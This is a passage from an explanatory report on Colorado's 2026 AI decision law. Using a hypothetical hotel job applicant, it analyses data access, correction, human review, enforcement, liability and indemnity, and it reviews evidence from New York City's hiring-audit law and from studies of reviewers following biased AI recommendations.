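One applicant's score of 61 reveals very little about a model. A competitor could learn much more by submitting hundreds of slightly different applications, but a company can detect that without withholding scores. The statute also excuses disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programs. Without her score, Elena would not know whether she had missed the pass mark by one point or by fifty, which would help her decide whether an appeal is worth her time. The score is also information about her, so it is natural to treat it as personal data.

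Other companies may hold some of the data. The October draft would require the chain to send Elena, within 15 days, a list of every third party that holds relevant data the chain does not, with instructions for contacting each one. The August draft did not require this. Crenshaw asked for 45 days and for a list of direct suppliers only.

### Correcting the date but not the score

A consumer has the right to correct personal data that is factually incorrect or materially inaccurate. The statute excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from this right. The October draft also has this exclusion, which was not in the August rules. Elena can therefore correct the date she left her last job, but she cannot ask the chain to change her score from 61 to 75 or to delete the prediction that she would leave within a year.

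Under the August draft, Elena could correct her data and then ask the chain to reconsider its decision, which meant repeating the decision process with the right date. If the program then gave her 74 points, she would pass. The chain would also have to send her the result.

Proving the mistake should be easy, because Elena put the right date on her application. Other applicants may have to send documents, and the chain would have to explain why it needed them. If the disputed information came from someone other than the applicant and the chain had nothing to support it, the August draft would require the chain to accept the applicant's word. The chain would have 45 days to act, and if it refused, it would have to give its reasons and explain how to appeal.

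Job applicants do not normally have this right under the Colorado Privacy Act, because its definition of a consumer excludes people acting as applicants or employees. The 2026 Act removes that exclusion for correcting data but does not expressly remove it for accessing data, so an employer might argue that Elena can correct information she has no right to see. That would be a strange result, and the 2026 Act's own definition of a consumer includes job applicants who live in Colorado. SIFMA has asked for the rules to limit that definition to jobs located in Colorado. Elena would then lose her rights if she applied from Denver for a job at the chain's hotel in Phoenix.

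The right to correct data does not help someone whose record is accurate. Suppose Elena really had been out of work for 22 months because she was caring for her father. The date would be right, and she could not correct the forecast that she would soon leave, even if she had spent 12 years in her previous job, because it is a prediction. Her only remaining right under the Act would be a human review.

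### What a human reviewer has to do

The statute requires the chain to offer "an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration" to the extent commercially reasonable. The chain chooses the reviewer, who must be trained and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must look at relevant primary evidence that is available and not accept the program's output by default. The chain must give the reviewer enough information to understand the program's purpose and limits, the kinds of data it uses, and the main factors behind the score.

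This is more than Crenshaw acknowledges when he argues that the statute requires only a trained person who can override the decision. His case against the details the department added is stronger. The August draft required that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. It also barred senior managers from steering the reviewer and required that the reviewer be protected from retaliation. The more serious the decision, the more the reviewer had to know about the subject. For a front-desk job, an experienced hotel manager who did not set the pass mark would probably qualify.

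The August draft also barred ADMT from assisting in the review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules keep a similar ban. The purpose is clear, since a reviewer who consults a second program might simply defer to it. But the August draft allowed a reviewer to repair a faulty program and run it again, which is hard to do without the program's assistance. The sensible interpretation is that a reviewer may test or rerun the program but must judge the applicant personally.

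#### Two kinds of review

The reviewer's job depends on what Elena writes in her request. The August draft described two kinds of review. If the program seems to have malfunctioned, the reviewer may get it corrected and repeat the process. If the program worked as designed but used the wrong factors or lacked important information, the reviewer would probably have to look at further evidence from her.

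A rejected applicant who asks for a human review risks getting one that doesn't examine the underlying evidence. In one of the draft's examples, a store uses a program to refuse a shopper a credit card, and she asks for a human review. The reviewer ends the review after finding that the program worked properly and that her credit score was below the limit.

If the hotel chain treated an applicant with a real 22-month break in the same way, it would confirm that the program had correctly subtracted points for 22 months and reject her again. Such a review hardly fits the statutory definition, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant evidence and not default to the output. It is also least useful against the most common kind of discrimination, in which a program works as designed but the design disadvantages a group.

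In another example from the draft, a landlord's program recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of recorded rule violations. The tenant sends evidence that an investigation cleared him of some of them, and the reviewer has to consider it. An applicant who asks for a second look should therefore also explain that the program used the wrong factor, describe why she was away from work, and attach evidence against the prediction, such as a reference from her 12-year job.

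#### When is a review commercially reasonable?

The main limit on the right is that a deployer can refuse a review altogether if it would not be "commercially reasonable." The August draft listed factors to weigh together, including the harm to the person and whether it can be reversed, the value of looking at the evidence, the deployer's size and capacity, the cost, and the supply of qualified reviewers. The deployer has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable.

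Whether reviews are reasonable will often depend on how many people ask for one. Suppose each review takes 20 minutes. If the hotel chain rejects 50 people for the front-desk job and all of them ask, the reviews take about 17 hours, which the chain could not easily call unreasonable. A large employer that rejects 1,000 people for one position would need about 333 hours if they all asked, but only about 33 if one in ten did. An employer that refuses everyone in advance because everyone might ask would have little specific evidence that the reviews would be unreasonable.

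The draft presumed that a review is reasonable when the outcome is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". Its examples include housing. Ogletree Deakins expects that the presumption could also apply to decisions that affect someone's livelihood, particularly dismissals. Elena's rejection probably would not qualify, because she can apply elsewhere. SIFMA wants to limit basic needs to food, shelter, clothing and medical care and to exclude loans explicitly. Under that list, losing a job would not qualify either, although people who lose their jobs can quickly lose their homes.

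AFSA argued that lenders did not have enough time to set up proper reviews, because they would have to find and train reviewers, give them access to the evidence and document their work. This is a reasonable argument for leniency in the first months but a weaker one for refusing reviews permanently, because the setup costs fall after the first year. EPIC and its allies, by contrast, want stronger rules, and Thornhill asked for records of what reviewers considered.

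#### The answer may come too late

Under both the August draft and the adopted rules, the chain must acknowledge Elena's request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The August draft would require the chain to tell her whether the reviewer upheld or overrode the decision, what kind of review it was, which factors mattered, and why. The reasons have to address her evidence, so a general description of how the program works is not enough.

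By April 2, however, 77 days will have passed since the rejection, and the chain may well have hired someone else. The August draft would suspend an adverse outcome during a correction or review "where possible". A landlord can let a tenant stay for six weeks, but a hotel that needs a receptionist will argue that it cannot wait. The Act does not require the chain to create a second job if Elena wins. She might get an interview for the next vacancy, and she would at least have a correct record. She can improve her chances by sending her request on the day the explanation arrives. The August draft would also prohibit retaliation, so the chain could not hold the request against her when she applies again.

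### Records until January 2030

For at least three years after the decision (until January 15, 2030, in Elena's case), the hotel chain must keep the records it reasonably needs to show compliance. The statute's examples include version numbers, change logs and notes on changes made to reduce risks. For a human review, the August draft added the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available, and a written justification for the result. Much of this can't be reconstructed later, so the chain has to record it during the review.

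The software company must keep each record for three years after creating it. If it wrote the program's documentation in December 2026, it could delete those documents in December 2029, a few weeks before the chain's duty ends. The gap grows if customers keep using the same version. The chain might still have the score of a person rejected in 2029 after the software company has deleted the documents that explain it. The chain can prevent this by saving a copy of the documents when it receives them.

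## Who enforces the law, and who pays when a system discriminates?

Only Colorado's attorney general can penalize a business that breaks the 2026 Act's rules on notices, explanations, records and reviews. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 most businesses will first get 60 days to fix the mistake. A person who suffers discrimination can sue under older laws, and the developer and the deployer each generally pay according to their share of the fault. The state has budgeted for less than half of one full-time position to enforce the Act, so few businesses are likely to face a case in the first years.

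A business can be liable for failing to give notice without being liable for discrimination, and vice versa. If the Denver hotel chain posts no notice but its program treats everyone fairly, it may owe a penalty to the state but nothing to its applicants. If it sends every notice on time but the program unlawfully disadvantages women, the women may have a case under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, although the attorney general has none under the 2026 Act.

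| | Missing notice, explanation, record or review | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The 2026 Act | Existing anti-discrimination laws |
| Who can sue | The attorney general only | The person affected, among others |
| Who receives the money | The state's general fund | The person affected |
| 60 days to fix it first | Usually, until 2030 | No |

### Penalties for missing notices

A new entry in the Colorado Consumer Protection Act makes a violation of the 2026 Act a deceptive trade practice. The entry does not mention intent or carelessness, so even an honest oversight counts.

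The state's penalty statute, in the copy on the legal research site CounselStack, allows up to $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is elderly. Each consumer or transaction involved counts as a separate violation. Until 2019 the limits were $2,000 and $10,000, according to *Consumer Protection Act*, the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the law that raised them. FindLaw's January 2025 copy of the statute also lists $20,000 and $50,000, so an amendment later that year did not change the maximums.

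The statute also penalizes anyone who "causes another to violate" the law. If the software company withheld documents that the hotel chain needed for its explanations, the attorney general could argue that the company had caused the chain's violations as well as committing its own.

District attorneys normally help enforce the Consumer Protection Act, as the table of contents in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 6-1-113* shows, and private citizens can also sue under it. Neither group can enforce the duties in the 2026 Act. Denver's district attorney, for example, could not take up a case that the attorney general had declined.

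### 500 applicants without a notice

Suppose the hotel chain hires staff for a new hotel in September 2027, after the court order suspending enforcement has ended. A website redesign has removed the link to the chain's notice. The program scores 500 applicants, and the chain rejects 400 of them without sending the explanations.

| Omission | People affected | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No notice before the program scored them | 500 | $10 million |
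| No explanation within 30 days | 400 | $8 million |
| Both | | $18 million |

If 25 of the 500 were elderly, the maximum for the missing notice alone would rise to $10.75 million.

The chain could argue that a missing link is a single violation, because one public notice would have satisfied the Act for everybody. The wording of the penalty statute favors the attorney general, because it counts violations by the number of consumers involved. But a court would probably award far less than the maximum. The statute sets no minimum, and a penalty of $200 for each missing notice would total $100,000, none of which would go to the applicants.

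### Sixty days to fix a mistake

The chain may well pay nothing. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, the attorney general must send a notice of violation before suing if the office considers a cure possible. If the chain received the notice on November 1, 2027, it would have until December 31 to cure the violation.

The Act does not define a cure, and the chain cannot give advance notice of decisions it has already made. A reasonable attorney general would probably accept that the chain had cured its violations if it restored the link, wrote to all 500 applicants, and offered the rejected ones the explanations and reviews they had missed, but a strict one could decide that no cure was possible and sue at once.

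| Situation | Must the attorney general offer 60 days? |
|---|---|
| The chain overlooked the missing link and can fix the problem | Yes |
| Its personnel director knew the notice was missing and carried on | No |
| The chain has violated the Act repeatedly | No |
| The attorney general considers a cure impossible | No |
| The attorney general sues in 2030 or later | No |

"Repeatedly" is the hardest of these terms to interpret. If violations were counted as they are in the penalty statute, one broken link would put the chain at 500 violations, and it would lose its 60-day cure period. Any business that missed two notices would lose it too, so the cure period would protect almost nobody. The more sensible reading is that a business violates the Act repeatedly when it makes the same kind of mistake again after having a chance to stop. Crenshaw asked for a similar rule, under which "knowing"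 and "repeated" would refer to systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors.

The attorney general may discover further violations during a lawsuit, for instance that the chain kept no records of its decisions. If the chain fixes such a violation within 60 days of written notice, the court may consider that when it sets the penalty.

The cure period can hurt applicants because a business that has not looked closely at the law can wait for a warning before it complies. By then, the people it rejected may have missed their chance at the job. The exception for knowing violations limits this strategy, but the attorney general has to prove what the business knew.

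The right to a warning ends on January 1, 2030. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, whether a business gets a warning depends on when the attorney general starts the case, not when the violation occurred. A business that fails to send a notice in November 2029 could therefore be sued in January 2030 without warning.

#### Two reports to the legislature

From January 2028 the attorney general must report on enforcement at the department's annual hearing before lawmakers. The report has to give separate figures for developers and deployers:

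- lawsuits filed and lawsuits completed
- cure periods offered, and how many ended without a cure
- violations for which the attorney general considered a cure impossible

The Act requires a report every January, but that requirement is in the same subsection as the cure period and expires with it on January 1, 2030. Unless the legislature extends it, there will be only two reports, in 2028 and 2029. The Act will then no longer require anyone to give lawmakers figures, so none will be required on what happens after businesses lose their right to a warning.

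The reports also don't have to include the number of complaints the office received or investigated. If the first report lists no lawsuits, lawmakers won't be able to tell whether businesses complied or the office had no time to investigate.

### Dividing the cost of discrimination

Discrimination claims go through a different process. An applicant who believes the hotel chain's program rejected her because she is a woman would normally start with a complaint to the Colorado Civil Rights Division, the state agency that investigates discrimination, and could later sue. The 2026 Act does not make her case easier to prove or extend her deadline to file the complaint while she waits for the chain's human review.

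The Act does affect whom she can sue. It provides that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" under state anti-discrimination laws when covered ADMT materially influenced the decision. Those laws were written mainly with employers, landlords and lenders in mind, so a software company might argue that the provision creates no new liability. Her lawyer could answer that the legislature had no reason to mention developers unless it meant those laws to cover them. Mobley v. Workday raises a similar question under federal law.

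If both businesses are at fault, the court divides the fault between them. Suppose a woman wins $120,000 because the program unlawfully penalized career breaks. The percentages below are assumptions, since the Act sets no formula:

| What happened | Software company pays | Hotel chain pays |
|---|---|---|
| The software company never tested for the problem, and the chain never compared results for men and women | 70%: $84,000 | 30%: $36,000 |
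| The software company warned the chain not to use the score for people with career breaks, and the chain ignored the warning | 25%: $30,000 | 75%: $90,000 |
| The chain used the hiring program to choose which employees to dismiss, a use the software company never offered | 0%: $0 | 100%: $120,000 |

If the software company in the first case had gone bankrupt, the woman might collect only $36,000. The Act does not create joint and several liability, which would let her collect everything from the chain, but it leaves that rule in place where existing law allows it. Since the 1980s, Colorado law has generally made each defendant in an injury case pay only its own share, unless the defendants deliberately planned the wrong together, so she would probably lose the software company's share.

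The businesses cannot use the 2026 Act to assign part of the fault to the applicant. The chain might argue that she should have explained her career break in her application, but a court can reduce her award for that reason only if existing law already allows it.

If she sues only the hotel chain, the chain can ask the court to add the software company under the ordinary rules of civil procedure. The chain has a strong reason to ask, because the court can hardly order a company that is not part of the lawsuit to pay its share.

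#### When the developer owes nothing

A developer is liable only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

The first condition protects a developer from misuse it did not invite. But any one of the listed items is enough to meet the condition, so a warning in the manual may not protect the developer. Even if the software company's manual prohibits automatic rejections, the company has marketed that use if its sales staff demonstrate it to customers, and has configured it if its engineers set up the pass mark of 70 for the chain.

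Because of the second condition, the dispute over the attorney general's rules also affects who pays for discrimination. A narrow definition of "materially influence" reduces the number of notices, but it could also let a developer avoid paying by calling its score a minor factor. The hotel chain might tell the attorney general that the score was too minor to require a notice, and later tell a judge that the score decided the outcome and the software company should pay. Its own records might contradict one of those statements.

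These rules on fault apply to state anti-discrimination law. If the woman sues under a federal statute, federal law determines who is liable and for how much.

### Contracts that shift the blame

Software contracts often contain an indemnity, a promise by one business to cover another's losses. Suppose the hotel chain signed a contract in 2025 promising to reimburse the software company for any discrimination claim over the program. In the first case above, the software company would pay the woman $84,000 and then bill the chain for it.

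The 2026 Act makes that promise void. Neither business can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination under Colorado law, and a clause that does this is void even if it does not use the word "indemnify". The chain would owe only its own $36,000. The Act makes no exception for contracts that predate it. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) recommends an immediate review of contracts with AI vendors. The law firm Lowenstein advises businesses to look for clauses that may become unenforceable after January 1, 2027.

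The ban exists because only the software company can retrain the program, and it has less reason to do so if its customers pay for the harm. Small employers usually have to accept a vendor's standard terms, so without the ban, many would have taken on that risk with no real choice.

The ban leaves businesses several options:

- The software company can promise to cover losses that its own mistakes cause the chain.
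- It can require the chain to cover claims from a use it never intended or offered, if it gave the chain the documents the Act requires.
- Either business can buy insurance against discrimination claims.
- The software company can raise its prices to reflect the risk.

Insurance also moves the cost to somebody else, as the banned arrangements do. But an insurer can charge more for a program with a record of discrimination, and an insured software company is more likely to be able to pay the woman her $84,000.

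The ban covers liability under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws but does not mention federal ones, so a software company could rewrite its contract to make customers reimburse it for federal claims only. The 2026 Act would not prevent such a clause, though a court might still refuse to enforce it on other grounds.

### Less than half a post

The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year of enforcement, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. McLeer (2026), in *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis*, a note from the legislature's budget staff, reports that the estimate was $100,403 and 0.8 of a post until the Department of Law supplied new information. The department's head had warned of a "massive enforcement challenge" under the 2024 Act, which was broader than the law this money will enforce.

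A 0.4 post is about 16 hours of work a week. If each complaint took 20 hours, one person working those hours could handle about 40 a year. The law covers employers, lenders, landlords and schools of every size, as well as nonprofits.

Enforcement is still possible on the small budget, which pays for additional staff, because the department can also assign lawyers it already employs. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) likewise estimated that the older law would add only minimal work, because the department would mostly respond to complaints. One successful case against a large vendor might also lead many of its customers to comply. But responding to complaints works poorly here, because people who never received a notice do not know they have anything to complain about. The office would have to look for missing notices itself, and 16 hours a week leaves little time for that.

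The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which narrows the likely cases further. This roughly matches the cure period rules, which give no right to a warning to a business that knowingly breaks the law. A business that makes an honest mistake in 2027 can therefore expect leniency under the policy. Until 2030, it will also normally get a chance to fix the mistake.

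Businesses have asked for more certainty than that. Crenshaw suggested introducing the duties in stages as an alternative to a twelve-month delay. If the department cannot change the dates, he wants it to say so publicly and write the promise of leniency into the rules. He also asked for an estimate of compliance costs, which the department had not produced.

The request for clear terms is reasonable, because "egregious" is vague without examples. The case for a full year's delay is weaker. The statute's duties begin on January 1 anyway, so postponing the rules would only leave businesses with less guidance. A delay would also leave applicants without protection for a year to spare businesses a risk that the cure period already reduces.

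### A new attorney general

Phil Weiser, the official who made the promise, will soon leave the job. He won the election for governor on November 3, 2026 (Frank, 2026, *Phil Weiser easily wins Colorado's governor's race against Victor Marx*), and will replace Jared Polis early in 2027 (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*).

Jena Griswold, a Democrat and Colorado's secretary of state, will become attorney general in January. She defeated the Republican Michael Allen after a campaign about rights, public safety and federal policy, according to KOAA's *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General* (2026). The campaign gave businesses little indication of how she will treat a company that fails to give a required notice, and Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that many people are wondering what to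 expect from her.

Griswold can keep, change or drop Weiser's enforcement policy because it was only a statement of intent. She will also decide when a violation can be cured and how much staff time to devote to enforcing the law.

As governor, Weiser will be able to sign or veto any amendment. He is unlikely to want the notices repealed, because in 2025 he suggested that deployers might start by only disclosing their use of AI.

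### Should applicants be able to sue over a missing notice?

Applicants cannot enforce the notice rules themselves, which makes both officials' choices matter more. The privacy group EPIC has criticized the legislature for not letting them sue. Colorado consumers can already sue over many other deceptive practices, so lawmakers had to write an exception to bar lawsuits over the notice rules.

The main argument for private lawsuits is that the state cannot check thousands of businesses with 0.4 of a full-time position. Lawyers who represent applicants would have a reason to look for violations that the attorney general has no time to find. The notices also support the older right to sue over discrimination. An applicant who never learns that a program rejected her will probably never ask whether it treats women fairly, so a business that hides its software may escape both kinds of liability.

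But a missing notice often causes little harm by itself. If the hotel chain forgot to tell a woman about its program and then hired her, she lost nothing. Lawmakers usually handle small or unprovable losses by setting a fixed sum for each violation, which adds up quickly when many people sue together. At $500 each, the chain would owe its 500 applicants $250,000 for one broken link, plus legal fees. It might settle even with a good defense, because fighting the case could cost more.

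In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that employees of the hamburger chain White Castle could have a separate claim for every fingerprint scan made without proper consent. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. Illinois lawmakers changed the statute the next year so that each person could recover only once.

Another objection to private lawsuits is timing. Courts have not yet interpreted "materially influence" or "commercially reasonable", and such lawsuits would require many judges to do so at once. A single enforcer can apply the terms more consistently while businesses learn the rules. This argument will weaken over time, and by 2030 the legislature will have decided that businesses no longer need a warning.

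The Illinois experience counts more against large fixed damages than against private lawsuits. Colorado could let a rejected applicant sue only for the explanation and her legal costs, and only after the business had ignored a written request for 60 days. The hotel chain could then easily avoid a lawsuit by answering the request, and lawyers would have little reason to look for technical violations. However, this would help only applicants who already suspected that a program had scored them. The others would still depend on the attorney general, who enforces the 2026 Act, to discover that the notice was missing.

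## Do audits, notices and human review reduce discrimination?

Nobody has yet shown that audits, notices or human review reliably reduce discrimination by automated decision systems. New York City required employers to publish audits of their hiring software, but few did. Applicants struggle to find notices, and notices do not show how a program treats a whole group. People who check an AI system's recommendations often copy its bias, although recruiters sometimes make the results fairer. Colorado's 2026 Act relies on notices and human review and does not require audits, so a program could disadvantage a group for years without anyone being legally required to check for it.

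### From prevention to explanation

The 2024 Act would have required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. Most of the 2026 Act's requirements instead help people understand and challenge decisions that have already gone against them.

| Dropped | Kept, with changes | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Notice before the decision | Coverage of software that follows fixed rules |
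| Impact assessments and risk programs | Explanation after an adverse outcome | Standards for human reviewers |
| Yearly check for discrimination | Correction of wrong personal data | Three years of compliance records |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Human review on request | 60 days to fix most violations, until 2030 |
| Public statements about high-risk systems | Developers' documentation for deployers | Division of fault, and a ban on some indemnities |

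Some observers see the new law as a retreat. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, contrasts the old law's steps against discrimination with the new one's focus on notice. ArentFox Schiff writes in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* that Colorado "scrapped" its original law. EPIC can be counted among them because it objects to the law's exemptions and to the draft rules.

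Others call the new law a refinement. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports the law firm Mintz's analysis that the law now covers more kinds of technology and that a company cannot avoid it just by keeping a person involved. Mintz also expects software vendors across the country to write the required documentation, because their Colorado customers will ask for it. According to Davis Polk, the new law has more exemptions, but a decision now only has to "relate to" someone's access to a job or a loan, where the old law required a material legal or similarly significant effect. Holland & Knight (2026) counts the special provisions for hospitals, insurers, lenders and schools as protections that the first law lacked or left underdeveloped.

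The two camps are mostly measuring different things. The new law covers some tools that the old one left out, but it requires much less of the companies that use them. Mintz describes it as a framework that makes organizations assess potential harms, but the statute doesn't require them to. The Denver hotel chain could send every notice on time without ever comparing its results for men and women. "Retreat" is the more accurate word for the change in protections against discrimination. How much Colorado lost depends on whether the requirements it dropped would have reduced discrimination.

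### New York City's audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely on certain hiring software to publish a yearly independent audit of its results by race and sex. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to half an hour on each employer looking for an audit report and the notice that the law also requires. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers about anything the students had missed.

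| | Employers | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, which the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for hiring in New York. Most employers in the sample recruit Cornell graduates, so restaurants and shops may behave differently.

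The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools, possibly most, fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down.

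Employers had a clear reason to hide bad results, though none of this proves that they did. The city sets no passing grade, so an employer can publish an audit with terrible results without breaking Local Law 144. But the same audit could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for publishing nothing at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

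An honest audit can also miss a gap. The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticize the city's measure for tools that produce scores, which compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1.0, which indicates no gap. But if the employer interviews only the top 40 applicants, and 30 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an auditing company, also list the reliability of the data among the law's problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

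The city did little to catch these failures. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

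*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) also reports that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department chose the 32 companies it checked from lists of employers with published audits, so it was checking companies that had at least tried to comply. It has since accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported.

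Colorado is likely to have the same trouble with enforcement. Its businesses also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and the attorney general has new funding for less than half a position to check them. Colorado's penalty of $20,000 per applicant may persuade more employers to comply than New York's maximum of $1,500 per violation per day, but only if they expect violations to be noticed.

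New York's experience is weaker evidence about the impact assessments that Colorado dropped. The 2024 Act would have kept those assessments private unless the attorney general asked for them, so companies would have had less reason to avoid writing honest ones. The duty of reasonable care would also have given companies a reason to fix the problems they found, whereas New York only requires them to publish the results. This combination might have worked better than New York's law, but it was never tested because Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect.

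### Do people find and use notices?

New York's notices were as hard to find as its audits. Students who found no notice had clicked through 17 pages on average, and those who found no audit had clicked through 19. Employers put the information in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy policies and diversity reports. In some of the texts that students took for notices, employers stated that they did not use such software. Only three notices mentioned the types of data the software used.

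The students never applied, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants, and the true number is probably higher. Still, the students were trained investigators who knew what to look for, and an ordinary applicant would do worse.

Colorado also accepts a public notice, but the link must be close to where people apply, which should make it easier to find. The benefit to applicants of reading it is less clear. *Null Compliance* concludes from earlier research that disclosure helps some people in some circumstances at best, and can backfire. In one study of hiring, equal-opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. In another, such statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal their background, and employers then discriminated against them more. Notices about software are different, but they could also discourage people from applying. Colorado's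 law does not let applicants ask for a person instead of automated scoring, so those who distrust it can only give up on the job.

The explanation that Colorado requires after a rejection is more promising. It describes the rejected person's own case and goes directly to her, so she does not have to search a website for it. New York's audit law requires no such explanation, so its poor record with notices does not show how well Colorado's explanations will work.

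The closest precedent is the credit-denial letter. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and an applicant whose credit report contributed to the refusal can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. But applicants may not read the letter or win their disputes, and many with a mistake on file may try another lender instead.

These letters are also much more useful for finding a wrong fact than an unfair rule. If a lender truthfully writes that it refused a woman because of irregular deposits, she can check her bank statements and confirm that her deposits were irregular. But she can't learn from the letter that the rule excludes far more women than men, or that irregular deposits don't predict missed payments. Colorado's explanations will have the same limit.

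### Do reviewers correct the software or copy it?

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment with 528 people to test whether such reviewers would notice a biased recommendation.

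Participants chose whom to interview for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates: two White men, two men who were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic, and an unqualified fifth man included to disguise the study's purpose. The four qualified candidates had résumés of similar quality. In some rounds participants saw no AI recommendations, and in others they saw recommendations that were balanced or favored one race. The researchers simulated the recommendations and based the moderate level of bias on how real language models ranked résumés.

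With no AI recommendations, or balanced ones, people chose White and other candidates equally often. When the recommendations favored a group, people favored it too, whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. HR Dive reports that people were slightly less biased than the most extreme recommendations but still followed them about 90% of the time. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI’s biases."

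The experiment probably exaggerates how often people would follow bad advice when hiring for a real job. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting the recommendation and had little else to base a choice on. A manager who sees the program reject an obviously stronger candidate has a reason to object. But the experiment is a fair test of close decisions, where a biased program can exclude one group without any single choice looking wrong.

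*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), however, offers some evidence that recruiters can make an AI system's candidate lists fairer. It scores the gender fairness of lists that the system and recruiters produced separately and together, with higher scores being fairer. The system's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. When recruiters chose among those recommendations, the score rose to 0.791. Recruiters who searched for candidates without using the recommendations scored 0.813. The fairest results came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched on their own.

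The two results are compatible. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants could choose from only five people, and the researchers deliberately biased the recommendations by race. The recruiters in the other study could look for candidates the system had not suggested, and that study measured outcomes by gender. Wilson and colleagues describe earlier research as inconsistent on whether people reduce or amplify an AI system's bias.

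#### A reviewer in Colorado

Colorado's human review happens later than the checks in either study. At the hotel chain, a rejected applicant has to ask for the review, and the reviewer then looks only at that applicant's case. The reviewer must have training and must not accept the score by default. She also has more than four minutes and may have new evidence from the applicant. These conditions should make her less likely to follow the program than someone choosing quickly among similar résumés.

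The content of the training matters. In the experiment, people with experience of hiring or AI were no better at resisting the bias. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links race with status. Their likelihood of choosing candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job could rise by 13%. HR Dive reports this as a 13% drop in bias, which is broader than what the researchers measured. A Colorado reviewer must also have access to the main factors behind the score, but research reviewed by Wilson and colleagues suggests that explanations only sometimes stop people from relying too much on AI.

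A reviewer who sees one file is also in a worse position than the participants, who saw White and non-White candidates side by side and still mostly missed the pattern. The hotel's reviewer sees only the woman who complained, so the reviewer cannot tell that the program treats a whole group differently. The recruiters also searched for better candidates, which the hotel's reviewer cannot do.

Even excellent reviews would barely change the overall result if few people asked for them. In the earlier example, the program rejected 40 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men because of long career breaks. The table assumes that half of all reviews overturn the rejection:

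| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks for a review | 90 | 60 | 0.67 |
| One in five rejected people asks | 91 | 64 | 0.70 |
| Every rejected person asks | 95 | 80 | 0.84 |
| The chain drops the career-break rule | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

The chain would have to reverse more than a third of its rejections to reach 0.8. It could do more by dropping a rule that does not help it choose good staff, but a reviewer who handles one case at a time has no duty to suggest that. Colorado gave up impact assessments, but Wilson and Caliskan (2025) call for more of them in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*.

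The experiment matters more for the manager who makes the original decision. Under the attorney general's October draft, she could look at the score first and still claim an independent review. People who have just seen a recommendation may believe they decided for themselves, but the results suggest that many did not, so her assurance is poor evidence that her review was independent.

### Why one rejection cannot reveal a pattern

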